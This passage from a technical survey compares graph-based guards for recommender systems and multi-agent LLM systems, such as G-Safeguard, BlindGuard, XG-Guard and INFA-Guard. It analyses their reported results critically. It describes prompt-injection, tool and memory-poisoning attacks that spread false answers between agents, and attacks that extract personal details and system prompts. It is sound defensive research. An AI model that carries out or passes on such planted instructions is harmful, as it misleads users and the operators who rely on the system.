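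In the same comparison, two detectors that look for groups of fakes, GAGE and MD-CBA, were better at catching AgentSA than PoisonRec, an older attack that uses reinforcement learning. On MovieLens 100K, both had an F1 of more than 0.92 against AgentSA, but only 0.72 and 0.71 against PoisonRec. Nguyen and colleagues explain that AgentSA's accounts all follow a shared prompt recipe, so their histories overlap. This suggests that a language model can leave detectable patterns across a group of accounts, even when each profile looks natural.

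These F1 scores also depend on a very high share of fake accounts. GAGE's figures imply that about 46% of the test accounts were fake, and that it caught 90.5% of them while flagging 4.9% of genuine users. If 1% of accounts were fake and those two rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 94% to about 16%.

### Language-model bots on social networks

Research on social networks offers indirect evidence. Bots there post messages and follow other accounts, and they don't need to share a target item. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) trained detectors on TwiBot-22, a collection of labelled Twitter accounts, and tested them on bots run by language models. The detectors included several GNNs as well as simpler methods that use account data or text. The bots came from four simulations, including BotSim, the source of the BotSim-24 dataset.

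This design tests whether detectors trained on one population of bots can recognise another. A low score would be hard to interpret because the platform, topics and human users may have changed along with the bots. AutoDAP's transfer from MovieLens to Amazon had the same problem.

A high score could also be misleading because of how the data was assembled. One of the simulations, OASIS, produced only agents, 1,000 of them, so the researchers added 1,000 human accounts. If few edges join the two groups, a GNN mostly averages bots with bots and humans with humans, which makes them easier to separate. Fake users of a recommender can't stay separate like this, because they have to share items with genuine users to influence what those users see.

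### Honest people who act through agents

All these experiments assume that an account run by a language model is fake. Nguyen and colleagues note that websites increasingly let AI agents rate items, post reviews and make purchases on people's behalf. An honest customer's review may then have the same fluent style as a fake one, and may even come from the same model.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 genuine users and 100 fake users run by language models. If no genuine users had language model agents, a detector that identified language model accounts perfectly would find fakes with 100% precision. If 5% of genuine users had agents, the detector would flag 500 of them along with the 100 fakes, and its precision would fall to 17%. If 20% had agents, its precision would be 5%. The detector would still correctly identify the accounts that use a language model, but the operator could no longer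 use that to decide which ones to remove.

The signals that survive better imitation may also weaken if honest users shop through agents. Many people who ask the same shopping assistant for cheap headphones could receive the same suggestion. If an update leads the assistant to recommend a little-known brand, hundreds of honest accounts may buy and review that product within a few days. To a group detector, they would look much like a batch of fake accounts with a shared target and a synchronised start. None of the experiments above included honest users with agents, so their false-alarm rates don't cover this case.

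A platform could ask for evidence that doesn't depend on who wrote the review, such as a payment and a delivery to a real address. This would make fake accounts more expensive, though sellers could still pay for purchases of their own products. It also wouldn't help when someone manipulates an honest customer's agent. Gu and colleagues warn that attackers could compromise agents built for legitimate purposes. The customer's account would then have a mostly genuine history with a few planted ratings. Deleting it would punish the customer, so a defence that reduces the weight of individual interactions would suit this case better than one that labels whole accounts.

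## Graph-based guards for groups of language-model agents

Someone who manipulates one language-model agent may also influence the agents that read its messages. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on a task together, for example by answering the same question and revising their answers after reading one another's. A false instruction in one agent's prompt can then lead the others to the wrong answer. The agents are the nodes of a graph, with an edge from one agent to another if the first sends messages to the second. Researchers have therefore built guards for these systems with many of the same tools they use for recommenders.

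### How G-Safeguard works

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, trained a GNN to find compromised agents from what they write. After each round of messages, the guard goes through five steps:

1. Turn everything an agent has written so far into an embedding, using a small pretrained text model. This is the node's starting embedding.
2. Turn the messages sent along each edge into an embedding of their own.
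3. Run a GNN that combines each agent's embedding with those of the agents it hears from and with the embeddings of their messages.
4. Convert each agent's final embedding into a probability that the agent is compromised.
5. Before the next round, remove the outgoing edges of every flagged agent, so that the others no longer receive its messages.

One layer of the GNN computes

$$\mathbf{h}_i^{(l)} = \text{COMB}\Big(\mathbf{h}_i^{(l-1)},\ \text{AGGR}\big\{\psi(\mathbf{h}_j^{(l-1)}, \mathbf{e}_{ji}) : j \in N_i\big\}\Big)$$

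where $N_i$ is the set of agents that send messages to agent *i*, and $\mathbf{e}_{ji}$ is the embedding of the messages from *j* to *i*. The function ψ merges the sender with its messages, AGGR pools the results over all senders, and COMB adds them to the agent's own embedding. In LightGCN, an edge only records that an interaction took place. Here it also has content, and the model learns how to use it.

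Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as the fake-user classifiers. The researchers chose which agents to corrupt, so they could label each agent themselves. All the training conversations came from agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

### What G-Safeguard prevented

Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of attack. In the prompt injection attack, some agents had instructions to spread wrong answers to commonsense questions (the CSQA dataset), exam questions (MMLU) or school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The tool attack used harmful instructions from InjecAgent, a collection of attacks on agents that use external tools. The memory attack put false statements into an agent's memory. The agents formed a chain, a tree, a star or a random network, and ran on one of five models from 2024.

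The attack success rate is the share of agents that give a wrong or harmful response. It includes ordinary mistakes, so the rate before the agents exchange any messages is a useful baseline. Each cell of the table gives three percentages for random networks: the rate before any messages, after three rounds without a guard, and after three rounds with G-Safeguard.

| Model | Prompt injection (CSQA) | Tool attack | Memory attack |
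|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.8 / 54.2 / 29.4 | 3.3 / 26.2 / 3.3 | 8.2 / 14.6 / 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | 20.0 / 44.1 / 21.6 | 0.8 / 3.3 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 16.4 / 11.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 / 53.6 / 36.8 | 48.3 / 65.0 / 53.3 | 10.7 / 44.7 / 17.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.6 / 41.1 / 27.2 | 5.0 / 17.5 / 24.2 | 10.0 / 41.5 / 30.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8 / 76.3 / 32.2 | 24.2 / 50.0 / 26.7 | 13.3 / 31.3 / 12.1 |

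On the commonsense questions, G-Safeguard prevented most of the spread for every model. With DeepSeek-V3, it prevented 84% of the increase. The detector was not trained on conversations from four of these five models, so it generalises across models to a useful extent.

The tool attack on GPT-4o-mini shows why messages between agents need a guard. Wang and colleagues chose cases in which the attack had failed against this model, but once other agents passed on the attack's instructions, 26% to 48% of agents misbehaved after three rounds, depending on the shape of the network.

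With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the guard raised the tool attack's success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points in all four shapes. One possible cause is that it silenced honest agents. If three of eight agents are attackers and the guard silences three honest agents instead, the attackers' share of the agents still sending messages rises from 38% to 60%.

Wang and colleagues also trained the guard on groups of eight agents and applied it, without retraining, to groups of 20 to 80. The attack success rate after three rounds fell from 22.8% to 2.2% with 80 agents and from 50.8% to 11.5% with 65.

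### BlindGuard: learning from normal conversations

Outside an experiment, labelled attackers are hard to come by. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, train their guard only on conversations without attackers. They describe each agent by three vectors placed end to end, which a small network *g* compresses:

$$\mathbf{z}_i = g\Big(\mathbf{x}_i \;\Big\|\; \sum_{j \in N_i} \hat A_{ij}\,\mathbf{x}_j \;\Big\|\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{x}_k\Big)$$

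The first vector is the embedding of the agent's own response, the second is a weighted sum over its neighbours, and the third is the average over all *N* agents. Miao and colleagues create corrupted agents for the network to detect by shifting some normal agents' response embeddings in a random direction, with the distance proportional to the embedding's length. A contrastive objective then draws the normal agents together and separates them from the corrupted ones. In use, an agent's anomaly score is the negative of its average similarity to all the agents, so the agent least like the rest gets the highest score.

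Flagging the agents least similar to the rest works only while honest agents are the majority. Suppose the similarity is 1 between agents that give the same answer and 0 otherwise. With five honest agents and three attackers, each honest agent has an average similarity of 5/8, counting itself, and each attacker has 3/8, so the attackers stand out. If two honest agents adopt the false answer before the guard acts, these averages swap and the three remaining honest agents look anomalous. Real embeddings contain more than the answer, but the example shows why such a guard has to act early. In a recommender system, the fake users of an obscure item can outnumber its real users from the start.

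Training without attack labels helps when the attack changes. Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on the memory attack, using the same commonsense questions. Its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.64, not far above guessing, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 when its training included the memory attack. BlindGuard, which trains without attack labels, did better in the transfer test, scoring between 0.73 and 0.79, but still made many mistakes.

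### XG-Guard: evidence from individual words

One embedding of a whole response can hide a short harmful instruction in otherwise ordinary text. XG-Guard, introduced in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), therefore embeds each token (a word or part of a word) as well as the full response. It runs a GNN at both levels and averages the results over all agents to obtain the theme of the conversation. It treats an agent as suspicious if the agent's response or individual tokens lie far from that theme. XG-Guard trains without attack labels by learning to match agents with the theme of their own conversation rather than that of a different one.

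The final score adds the two levels together after putting them on the same scale:

$$s = \hat s_{\text{response}} + \text{Cov}(\hat s_{\text{response}}, \hat s_{\text{token}})\;\hat s_{\text{token}}$$

The covariance is positive when the two levels tend to rank agents in the same order. When they tend to rank them in opposite orders, it is negative and the formula reverses the token scores. Against the tool attack in tree-shaped networks, XG-Guard had an AUROC of 0.996. This fell to 0.483 when Pan and colleagues simply averaged the two levels instead, and to 0.907 when they left out the token information.

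The token scores also serve as an explanation. In one example, XG-Guard highlighted the phrase "find the personal details". It sometimes highlights punctuation marks too, because the text model mixes information from nearby words into them. The highlights can show an operator where to look, but they don't prove that those words caused the harm.

Pan and colleagues tested all three guards in the same setup, using GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the attack success rate after three rounds, averaged over the four network shapes. The AUROC for finding the attackers is in brackets.

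| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (CSQA) | 40.2% | 18.8% (0.996) | 24.3% (0.779) | 22.5% (0.897) |
| Tool (InjecAgent) | 41.4% | 7.2% (0.994) | 15.0% (0.858) | 7.3% (0.992) |
| Memory (PoisonRAG) | 22.3% | 4.5% (0.992) | 11.4% (0.813) | 4.3% (0.992) |
| Memory (CSQA) | 25.1% | 5.4% (0.958) | 14.4% (0.743) | 2.1% (0.938) |

XG-Guard nearly matches G-Safeguard in three of the four rows, although it was trained without the labelled attackers that G-Safeguard learned from. For prompt injection, the differences between the guards are small compared with the ordinary error rate on these questions, which was 20% or more in most of Wang and colleagues' tests.

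The AUROC scores come from an unusually easy version of the problem. Each test had exactly three attackers, and each guard flagged exactly three agents. The gaps between most of the published scores are consistent with 60 test conversations among eight agents, with the AUROC calculated from the flags alone. If the scores were calculated that way, BlindGuard's 0.779 means that it caught about 72% of the attackers and flagged 17% of the honest agents. A guard that always flags three agents would silence three honest ones in a conversation with no attackers. An operator would have to replace the fixed number with a threshold, and these comparisons don't show how well that would work.

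Small differences between guards are also uncertain because the experiments don't always replicate. Both studies tested TAM, a general-purpose graph anomaly detector, with the same model, network shapes and memory attack on CSQA. The attack success rate with TAM was 13% to 27% in Miao and colleagues' tests, but 38% to 42% in Pan and colleagues' tests, which is worse than with no defence.

### INFA-Guard: attackers and the agents they influence

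Cutting off an attacker doesn't correct the agents that have already adopted its false answer, and they can go on spreading it. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-GUARD*, call a non-attacking agent infected if it started with a correct response and later gave a wrong one. When they dealt with only the attackers, the attack success rate after three rounds was higher than when they also dealt with the infected agents, by 11% for the memory attack and 30% for the tool attack.

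Their guard, INFA-Guard, estimates two probabilities for each agent, one for being an attacker and one for being infected. Its inputs include how the agent's responses have changed since the previous round, because an infected agent changes its answer while an attacker may have been wrong from the beginning. It also uses the graph to judge whether an infection is plausible. During training, it adds a penalty for each agent *i*,

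$$P_i^{\text{inf}}\,\Big(1 - \max_{j \in N_i} P_j^{\text{atk}}\Big)^2 \Big(1 - \max_{j \in N_i} P_j^{\text{inf}}\Big)^2$$

where the two maxima cover the agent's neighbours. If an agent has an infection probability of 0.8 and no neighbour scores above 0.1 on either count, the penalty is 0.52. If one neighbour has a 0.9 probability of being an attacker, it drops to less than 0.01. The guard thus learns to look for infected agents next to suspicious ones, much as FAP spreads suspicion from known fakes. The reasoning fails if an agent changes to a wrong answer by itself, or takes it from a document that no other agent has read.

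INFA-Guard replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of an agent that looks honest, and uses a language model to correct the responses of infected agents. With GPT-4o-mini in random networks, the tool attack succeeded 2.1% of the time against INFA-Guard, 13.1% against G-Safeguard and 67.5% without a defence. The corresponding rates were 6.1%, 18.0% and 38.3% for the memory attack, and 23.3%, 31.7% and 59.3% on the commonsense questions. With a Qwen3 model, however, another defence called AgentSafe did better against the tool attack, reducing its success rate to 0.3%, compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard.

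These figures aren't comparable with those for XG-Guard, because the undefended rates differ so much between the studies. For prompt injection on CSQA in random networks, the undefended rate was 59.3% in Zhou and colleagues' experiment and 38.0% in Pan and colleagues', although both used GPT-4o-mini. The main results for INFA-Guard don't include BlindGuard or XG-Guard.

Replacing an agent with a copy of an honest one is reasonable when all the agents are answering the same question. It is less suitable when each agent has a different job, because the group loses whatever the replaced agent contributed. For example, a copy of one customer's agent cannot replace an agent that represents another customer.

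All four guards need at least one round of responses before they can act. *SAIGuard* (2026) is designed to act earlier by simulating the state of communication, and its tests compare it with G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard.

### Tests by other groups

The developers of these guards tested them on attackers they had planted themselves. GAMMAF, a 2026 benchmark, standardises this kind of test. According to *CatchBench* (2026), GAMMAF injects adversarial agents into its own debate simulator and measures both the attack's success and how accurately guards detect the planted agents.

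Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBench*, looked instead for mistakes that agents make without an attacker. Their agents solve puzzles modelled on an escape room, where a program can check every step. The agents ran on five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. About a fifth of the 17,180 actions in the detection test were wrong. Ma and colleagues tried 25 detectors, including G-Safeguard.

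With full labels, G-Safeguard had an AUROC of 0.83. Two standard methods that use no graph did better. XGBoost, which builds a sequence of decision trees, scored 0.88, and a random forest scored 0.86. When only 5% of the wrong actions had labels, G-Safeguard scored 0.80 and tied for first. These results are compatible with its score of 0.99 on planted attackers, because detecting an honest mistake in one action is a different task from detecting an agent that argues for a false answer throughout a conversation. They show that a high score on planted attacks is weak evidence that a method can detect unplanned errors.

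When one error led to others, detectors were slightly worse at catching the first error than the same kind of error in isolation. Errors in the middle of the chain were easier to catch, by up to 12 percentage points. A guard meant to stop a false claim at its source therefore has to catch the error that is hardest to detect.

### Does the graph add anything to reading the messages?

G-Safeguard combines a text model with a GNN, so its success doesn't show that it needs the GNN. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, separated the contributions of the two more carefully, but for a single agent. Each graph covers one session. The nodes are the agent's calls to external tools, and the edges link consecutive calls and calls that pass data to each other. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, and no task appeared in both the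 training and test sets.

| Detector | Graph? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on text embeddings | No | 0.975 |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression on text embeddings | No | 0.917 |
| Graph convolutional network | Yes | 0.902 |
| Neural network on text embeddings | No | 0.896 |
| Graph attention network | Yes | 0.891 |
| GraphSAGE without the text | Yes | 0.640 |

Most of the information useful for detection was in the text. Given the same text embeddings, a GNN did about as well as a simple neural network, and decision trees did better than both. The attacks mainly changed the content of the tool calls, so the order of the calls was little help in detecting them. All the attacked sessions came from one language model and the normal ones from eight, so the high scores may partly come from detectors recognising that model's style rather than the attacks.

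Zavrak also found that the usual random split into training and test data inflates the results. When the same tasks appeared in both, the AUROC of a graph attention network rose from 0.891 to 0.992. When the network was not given the text, it rose from 0.640 to 0.898. Scores close to 1 for any of these guards are a reason to check whether the test conversations shared questions with the training data.

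A graph-based guard has more information when it monitors a group of agents, because it can compare each agent's response with the others'. In Miao and colleagues' tests, BlindGuard became much less accurate when they removed both the neighbours' embeddings and the group average. But a program could compute the group average from a list of responses, without a graph of who sent what to whom. XG-Guard's theme is a similar average.

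Guards that only read messages have had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues tested Inspector, which adds an agent to review the others' messages. With GPT-4o-mini, it did better than G-Safeguard on the commonsense questions, with an attack success rate of 26.9% against 31.7%, but worse on the other four tests. With Qwen3, it left 76.3% of agents misled on the commonsense questions, compared with 26.3% for G-Safeguard. In Ma and colleagues' tests, versions of the open model Gemma that judged actions without examples had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.60. But these comparisons are between a trained detector and an untrained reader, so they don't isolate the value of the graph either.

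A direct way to test whether the graph helps is to train the same detector twice on the same text and labels, once with the real edges and once with the edges shuffled. If the scores hardly differ, knowing who talks to whom doesn't help find attackers. It could still help trace a false claim to its source, because two agents may write the same wrong answer when one invented it and the other copied it. Whatever detector the operator uses, the edges also determine which messages to block.

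### How the two kinds of graph differ

| | User-item graph | Graph of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes | Hundreds to millions | 8 in training, up to 80 in tests |
| Meaning of an edge | A rating, click or purchase | Messages, with a direction and text |
| Labels | Few and often disputed | Certain, but only for planted attacks |
| Typical share of attackers in tests | About 1% to 5% | 3 of 8 |
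| Speed of spread | When the platform updates its model | Within a few rounds of messages |
| Suspect | Usually an account made for the attack | A compromised agent, or an honest one that it misled |
| Usual response | Remove the account or lower its weight | Block, replace or correct the agent |

The effect of a false alarm depends on the number of nodes. On a platform with nine million users, a false-alarm rate of 1% affects 90,000 people, but the recommender can still learn from everyone else. In a group of eight agents, silencing one honest agent removes an eighth of the group, and perhaps the only one with the right answer. However, a person could review every flag in a group of eight, which would be impossible on a platform with millions of accounts.

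In LightGCN, a few fake users lose influence as an item gains genuine ones, but an agent that accepts a false claim can repeat it in full to everyone who reads its messages. In the tests with DeepSeek-V3, the share of wrong answers rose from 24% to 76% in three rounds. Rebuilding the detection graph once a day, as Xianyu does, would be far too slow to stop this spread.

The last difference is that a compromised agent may belong to an honest person and may return to normal once someone removes the false instruction or memory. A fake account exists to deceive, so the platform loses nothing by deleting it. Fake-user detectors have no close counterpart to the distinction between attackers and infected agents, although an honest customer with a few planted ratings presents a similar problem.

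Several techniques from recommender defences still work for groups of agents. G-Safeguard learns from labelled examples, as GraphRfi and CARE-GNN do. Cutting an agent's outgoing edges has the same effect on the other agents as giving a user a trust weight of 0 in aggregation. The known weaknesses of recommender defences probably apply to the agent guards too, and the main tests of all four guards don't include adaptive attacks.

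A detector trained on recommender data can't be reused on groups of agents, or the reverse, because the inputs differ. G-Safeguard takes sentence embeddings on its nodes and edges, while a fake-user detector takes ratings, item counts or embeddings learned from purchases. Even if the inputs matched, the patterns would differ. AutoDAP did badly when it was moved from film ratings to Amazon data, and G-Safeguard performed close to chance when only the type of attack changed. Researchers have since applied G-Safeguard and BlindGuard to recommenders made of language-model agents, where the nodes are users and items but the edges carry text.

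## Experiments on recommenders made of language-model agents

The main experiments so far use AgentCF, a recommender in which every user and every item is a language-model agent. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2023) designed it to simulate how people shop. They tested it on Amazon data for CDs and office products, with samples of only 100 users because the language model was expensive to run.

### How AgentCF learns

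Each user agent has a short-term memory, which is a brief text about the user's current tastes, and a long-term memory, which stores earlier versions of that text. Each item agent has a single memory, which starts with the item's title and category and later also describes the people who like the item. These texts serve the same purpose as embeddings in LightGCN, and the language model that reads and writes them never changes.

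AgentCF learns from one recorded purchase at a time:

1. Pair the item the user bought with a popular item the user didn't buy.
2. Let the user agent read both items' memories, choose one item and explain the choice.
3. Compare the choice with the real purchase.
4. If the choice was wrong, have the language model rewrite the user's memory and the bought item's memory.
5. Repeat until the agent chooses correctly or reaches a limit on the number of attempts.

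In one of the paper's examples, a user agent that likes both guitar rock and dance pop chooses a Prince collection, although the real user bought *Highway to Hell*. The language model then adds to the user agent's memory that the user values classic rock, and to the memory for *Highway to Hell* that the album suits people who like energetic guitar music. Any user agent that later considers the album will read that note, so information about one user's taste reaches other users' agents through the album.

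Zhang and colleagues showed this spread directly by giving one user agent a preference that wouldn't have arisen by itself. As the agents interacted, more and more of those with similar histories expressed the same preference, though it was rarer further from the source. Zhang and colleagues regarded the spread as a strength, because collaborative filtering depends on preferences passing between similar users.

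### Why planted text spreads without retraining

In a conventional recommender, a fake rating changes what other people see only after the platform updates its model. In AgentCF, planted content reaches the next agent that reads the rewritten memory, with no such delay. Genuine users' interactions also dilute planted content less predictably than in LightGCN, because a language model that summarises many interactions might drop a planted claim or repeat it in full.

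Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VirusCascade*, measured how widely such a claim spreads in AgentCF. They gave one artificial user a memory containing four rare phrases, let it take part in one round of interactions, and then removed it. The 100 ordinary users continued for four more rounds. By the end, one of the phrases had appeared in the short-term memory of 38% of them, compared with 2% in runs without the artificial user. Judging from the sample sizes, the number of such users was 2 after the first round, then about 18, 29, 30 and finally 38 after the later rounds.

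Once a phrase had entered a user's memory, it usually stayed. In each later round, 78% to 82% of these users still had at least one of the phrases, even though AgentCF kept rewriting the memory text. The figure for four rounds later is less certain because it is based on only about two users per run.

The planted claim also spread more to users closer to the artificial user in the user-item graph. Hao and colleagues checked whether each user's final memory agreed with the claim, which is a stricter test than whether it contained one of the phrases. It agreed for 34% of the 12 users who shared an item with the artificial user, 26% of the 25 users one step further away, and 7% of the other 63. That is about 15 of the 100 users, so the 38% overstates how many took on the claim. In a control experiment, the artificial user had the same interactions but no planted claim, and nobody's memory came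 to agree with it, so the text must have caused the spread. Items with many connections accounted for a disproportionate share of the spread.

### An experiment with 100 users and two variables

In *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (RecSys, 2026) tested whether guards designed for groups of agents in general also work in AgentCF. They took 100 users from MovieLens 100K, ran the agents on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and compromised a quarter of the user agents and a quarter of the item agents.

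In the main test of spread, adapted from an earlier study called NetSafe, the compromised agents promote an obscure idea, such as a little-known film genre. After every turn, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether each agent's memory has taken up the idea. The contamination rate is the share of initially uncompromised agents whose memory has taken it up.

Hu and colleagues varied two quantities:

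- *k* is the number of items each user considers per turn, from one to three.
- ρ is the number of users per catalogue item. With 100 users and catalogues of 200, 100 or 50 films, it is 0.5, 1 or 2.

An item therefore has ρ*k* contacts with users per turn on average. For example, with two candidates per user and 50 films, each film averages four contacts.

This version of AgentCF updates the memories of both items when a user compares them. In the original, Zhang and colleagues left the rejected item's memory unchanged because the language model tended to exaggerate the item's faults. The extra update could affect the results because it gives planted content another way to enter an item's memory. Hu and colleagues describe MovieLens 100K as AgentCF's standard dataset, but the original experiments used Amazon data.

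Without a guard, contamination rose quickly and then levelled off. Agents could recover, because later interactions with honest agents sometimes led the language model to correct a memory. A denser catalogue (a higher ρ) increased item contamination but had no consistent effect on users.

Planted content spread much more easily from item descriptions than from user memories. Content in descriptions reached users directly and then spread back to other items, while content in user memories reached items but did not easily reach other users. A seller who writes a product's description may therefore have more influence than someone who controls a batch of user accounts, although shilling research usually assumes the opposite. Changing individual words in a description had much less effect than planting an idea, because the language model corrects odd wording when it rewrites a memory but keeps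 the meaning.

Hu and colleagues also tested attacks meant to extract information, such as personal details stored in a user's memory or the system's own prompts. Leaks began faster when users considered more items per turn. Leaks of personal details ended at almost the same level with two or three items per turn, well above the level with one. Catalogue size had little effect on attacks that only extracted information.

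### G-Safeguard in a user-item graph

The original G-Safeguard, which cuts off the agents it flags, worked on agents that all had the same role. Hu and colleagues kept its type of GNN and training procedure but rebuilt the graph. In their graph, the nodes are user and item agents, and each edge carries embeddings of the agents' memories over a window of recent turns.

The table gives contamination rates without and with G-Safeguard.

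| *k* | ρ | Contacts per item per turn | Users | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 31.6% → 3.3% | 56.6% → 59.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 22.4% → 3.9% | 48.0% → 42.7% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 32.2% → 5.9% | 62.5% → 47.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 30.3% → 5.3% | 75.0% → 50.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 30.3% → 11.2% | 76.9% → 56.4% |

G-Safeguard reduced the contamination of users by 82% to 90% in the first four settings and by 63% in the densest catalogue. Items remained heavily contaminated in every setting, and at *k* = 1 their contamination rate was slightly higher with the guard than without it. The percentages for ρ = 1 are consistent with 76 honest users and 76 honest items, which would mean that at *k* = 1 the number of contaminated users fell from 24 to two or three, while the number of contaminated items rose from 43 to 45 or 46. An increase of two or three items could easily be chance, and Hu and colleagues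 leave significance tests over repeated runs to future work.

The difference between users and items may come from the bipartite structure, in which items take up planted content mainly from users, and users mainly from items. If G-Safeguard found most of the compromised items but missed many compromised users, users would be safe while items continued to receive the content. Detection rates for each role would test this, but the paper reports only contamination.

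Another possible cause is that items recover slowly. After G-Safeguard cuts off an attacker, the agents that the attacker misled still need later honest interactions to correct them. Every user acts in every turn, but an item must wait until a user considers it. The table fits this explanation fairly well, because the guard had almost no effect on item contamination in the two settings with one contact per turn but reduced it by 15 to 25 percentage points in the other three. INFA-Guard, which also corrects misled agents, might therefore help items more, but Hu and colleagues didn't test it.

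Recommendations may still be unsafe despite the low user rates. AgentCF reads the memories of candidate items when it ranks them, so planted text in an item's memory can affect the ranking even if the user's memory is clean. With the guard running at *k* = 3, half of the honest items still had contaminated memories. A user who considers three honest items chosen at random would encounter at least one contaminated memory about 88% of the time.

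### BlindGuard and the uneven contacts of items

BlindGuard learns from normal behaviour alone. Hu and colleagues kept its training method but changed the network that describes each agent, so that it combines, in stages, the agent's own features with those of its neighbours and the whole group. They hoped the new network would cope better with differences in how many contacts users and items have.

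The rebuilt BlindGuard moderately reduced user contamination in most settings but gave items little protection except in the densest catalogue. Hu and colleagues describe these results without listing the rates.

They suggest that items' uneven numbers of contacts hampered the detector. Every user has exactly *k* contacts per turn, but some items have many contacts and others have few or none. If neighbours are independent, the average of nine neighbours' embeddings varies a third as much as a single neighbour's embedding. A normal item with one contact can therefore look unusual beside items with many, and a detector that searches for unusual agents may flag it.

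Elsewhere in the paper, Hu and colleagues treat the number of contacts as nearly equal across items, because they resampled the catalogue uniformly. The two statements are compatible if items have similar averages but differ from turn to turn. If each user considered two films chosen at random, about 37% of films would have no contact in a given turn in the catalogue of 200, 13% in the catalogue of 100, and 2% in the catalogue of 50. Contacts would then be most even in the densest catalogue, the only one in which BlindGuard clearly helped items. This supports the conjecture but doesn't establish it, because the catalogues differ in other ways. Comparing false alarms for items with many and few contacts would be a more direct test.

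### T-Guard and M-Guard

Hu and colleagues also adapted two defences that other researchers had designed for particular attacks. One of them, T-Guard, traces how suspicion could spread along the edges of the graph, as FAP does. It then blocks all memory updates for the most suspect agents, blocks some updates for less suspect ones, and leaves the rest alone. Hu and colleagues dropped the original version's check of images against text because their system has no images.

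The experiments tested T-Guard against an attack that plants content in items connected to many users. At ρ = 1, the contamination rates changed as follows:

| *k* | Users | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% → 35.5% | 27.6% → 13.2% |
| 2 | 64.5% → 50.0% | 73.7% → 52.6% |
| 3 | 68.4% → 32.9% | 81.6% → 50.0% |

T-Guard protected users less well than G-Safeguard, but it faced a different attack, so the results don't show which guard is better. How well T-Guard protected items depended strongly on the catalogue. With *k* = 2, it reduced item contamination from 70.7% to 19.3% in the sparsest catalogue, but only from 87.2% to 76.9% in the densest.

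M-Guard relies more on language models. One model checks whether responses reveal the system's prompts and, if they do, adds a warning to the next input. A supervising agent checks the other agents, more often if they have important roles or central positions. M-Guard also adds protective instructions to every agent's prompt in advance. It suppressed contamination more strongly in denser catalogues during the early turns, but for items this pattern disappeared once contamination levelled off.

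### Predicting contamination with an epidemic model

Simulating hundreds of language-model agents is expensive, so Hu and colleagues looked for a formula that would rank the settings by risk in advance. They borrowed a model of an infection that leaves no immunity, since an agent that has recovered can take up the same content again. Write $x_U$ and $x_I$ for the shares of contaminated users and items. For users, the model is

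$$\frac{dx_U}{dt} \approx \beta_U(1-x_U)\left[1-(1-x_I)^k\right] - x_U\left[(1-x_I)\,k\,\gamma + r\right]$$

The first term is the rate at which clean users become contaminated. It contains the chance that at least one of a user's *k* items is contaminated, multiplied by users' susceptibility, $\beta_U$. The second term is recovery, which happens partly through contact with clean items (γ) and partly without it (*r*). The equation for items has the same form, with ρ*k* contacts instead of *k*.

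To get a simple score, Hu and colleagues assumed that only the originally compromised agents pass content on. If $\alpha_I$ is the share of compromised items, the predicted odds that a user is contaminated are

$$R_U = \frac{1-(1-\alpha_I)^k}{(1-\alpha_I)\,k\,\gamma + r}$$

with $\beta_U$ absorbed into the other two constants. With a quarter of the items compromised, the numerator is 0.25, 0.44 and 0.58 for one, two and three candidates. The expected number of honest contacts is 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25. More candidates therefore increase both exposure and recovery, and the constants decide which effect wins. If *r* is zero, the predicted risk falls as *k* rises. If *r* is larger than γ, the risk rises, and for values of *r* between about a quarter and five-sixths of γ it is highest at *k* = 2.

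The formula can produce so many different rankings that fitting it to known results is weak evidence that it would predict new ones. Hu and colleagues fitted γ and *r* separately for each attack and role, choosing the values that best matched the observed order. The match was still uneven, and they concluded that the formula is too simple. It doesn't contain ρ, for example, so it predicts the same user contamination for all three catalogues, but the rates in the unguarded runs for G-Safeguard were 22.4%, 32.2% and 30.3%.

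### False quarantines and recommendation quality

Hu and colleagues don't report how many honest agents the guards quarantined. This matters because a guard could lower contamination just by cutting many edges. Quarantining every agent would stop the spread completely, but no agent could learn from any other.

As with fake-user detectors, false alarms would make up a larger share of flags if fewer than one in four agents were attackers. A false quarantine could harm an item, because users might no longer read its description and the recommender would have little reason to suggest it.

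Hu and colleagues don't measure recommendation quality while a guard is running either. They list this as a limitation, along with the small group of users, the single dataset and the lack of adaptive attackers. They also note that changing *k* changes the agents' task from judging one film to ranking three, so the number of contacts may not be the only cause of the differences.

The judge's labels are another source of uncertainty. Hu and colleagues spot-checked them by searching for the planted content directly, but didn't compare them systematically with human judgements. If the judge wrongly marked 3% of clean memories as contaminated, that would explain nearly all of the 3.3% contamination that remained among users at *k* = 1. Such errors would hardly affect the comparison with 31.6%, but they would make it impossible to tell good guards apart.

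Contamination rates also depended on the language model, and were lower in systems built on the two Claude 4.5 models than in those built on Mixtral 8x7B or Llama 4 Maverick. Hu and colleagues think that newer models have more world knowledge and correct false content more often when they update a memory. One of the Claude models was also the judge, so a check by an unrelated model would make this comparison more convincing.

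### Defences that inspect text and images

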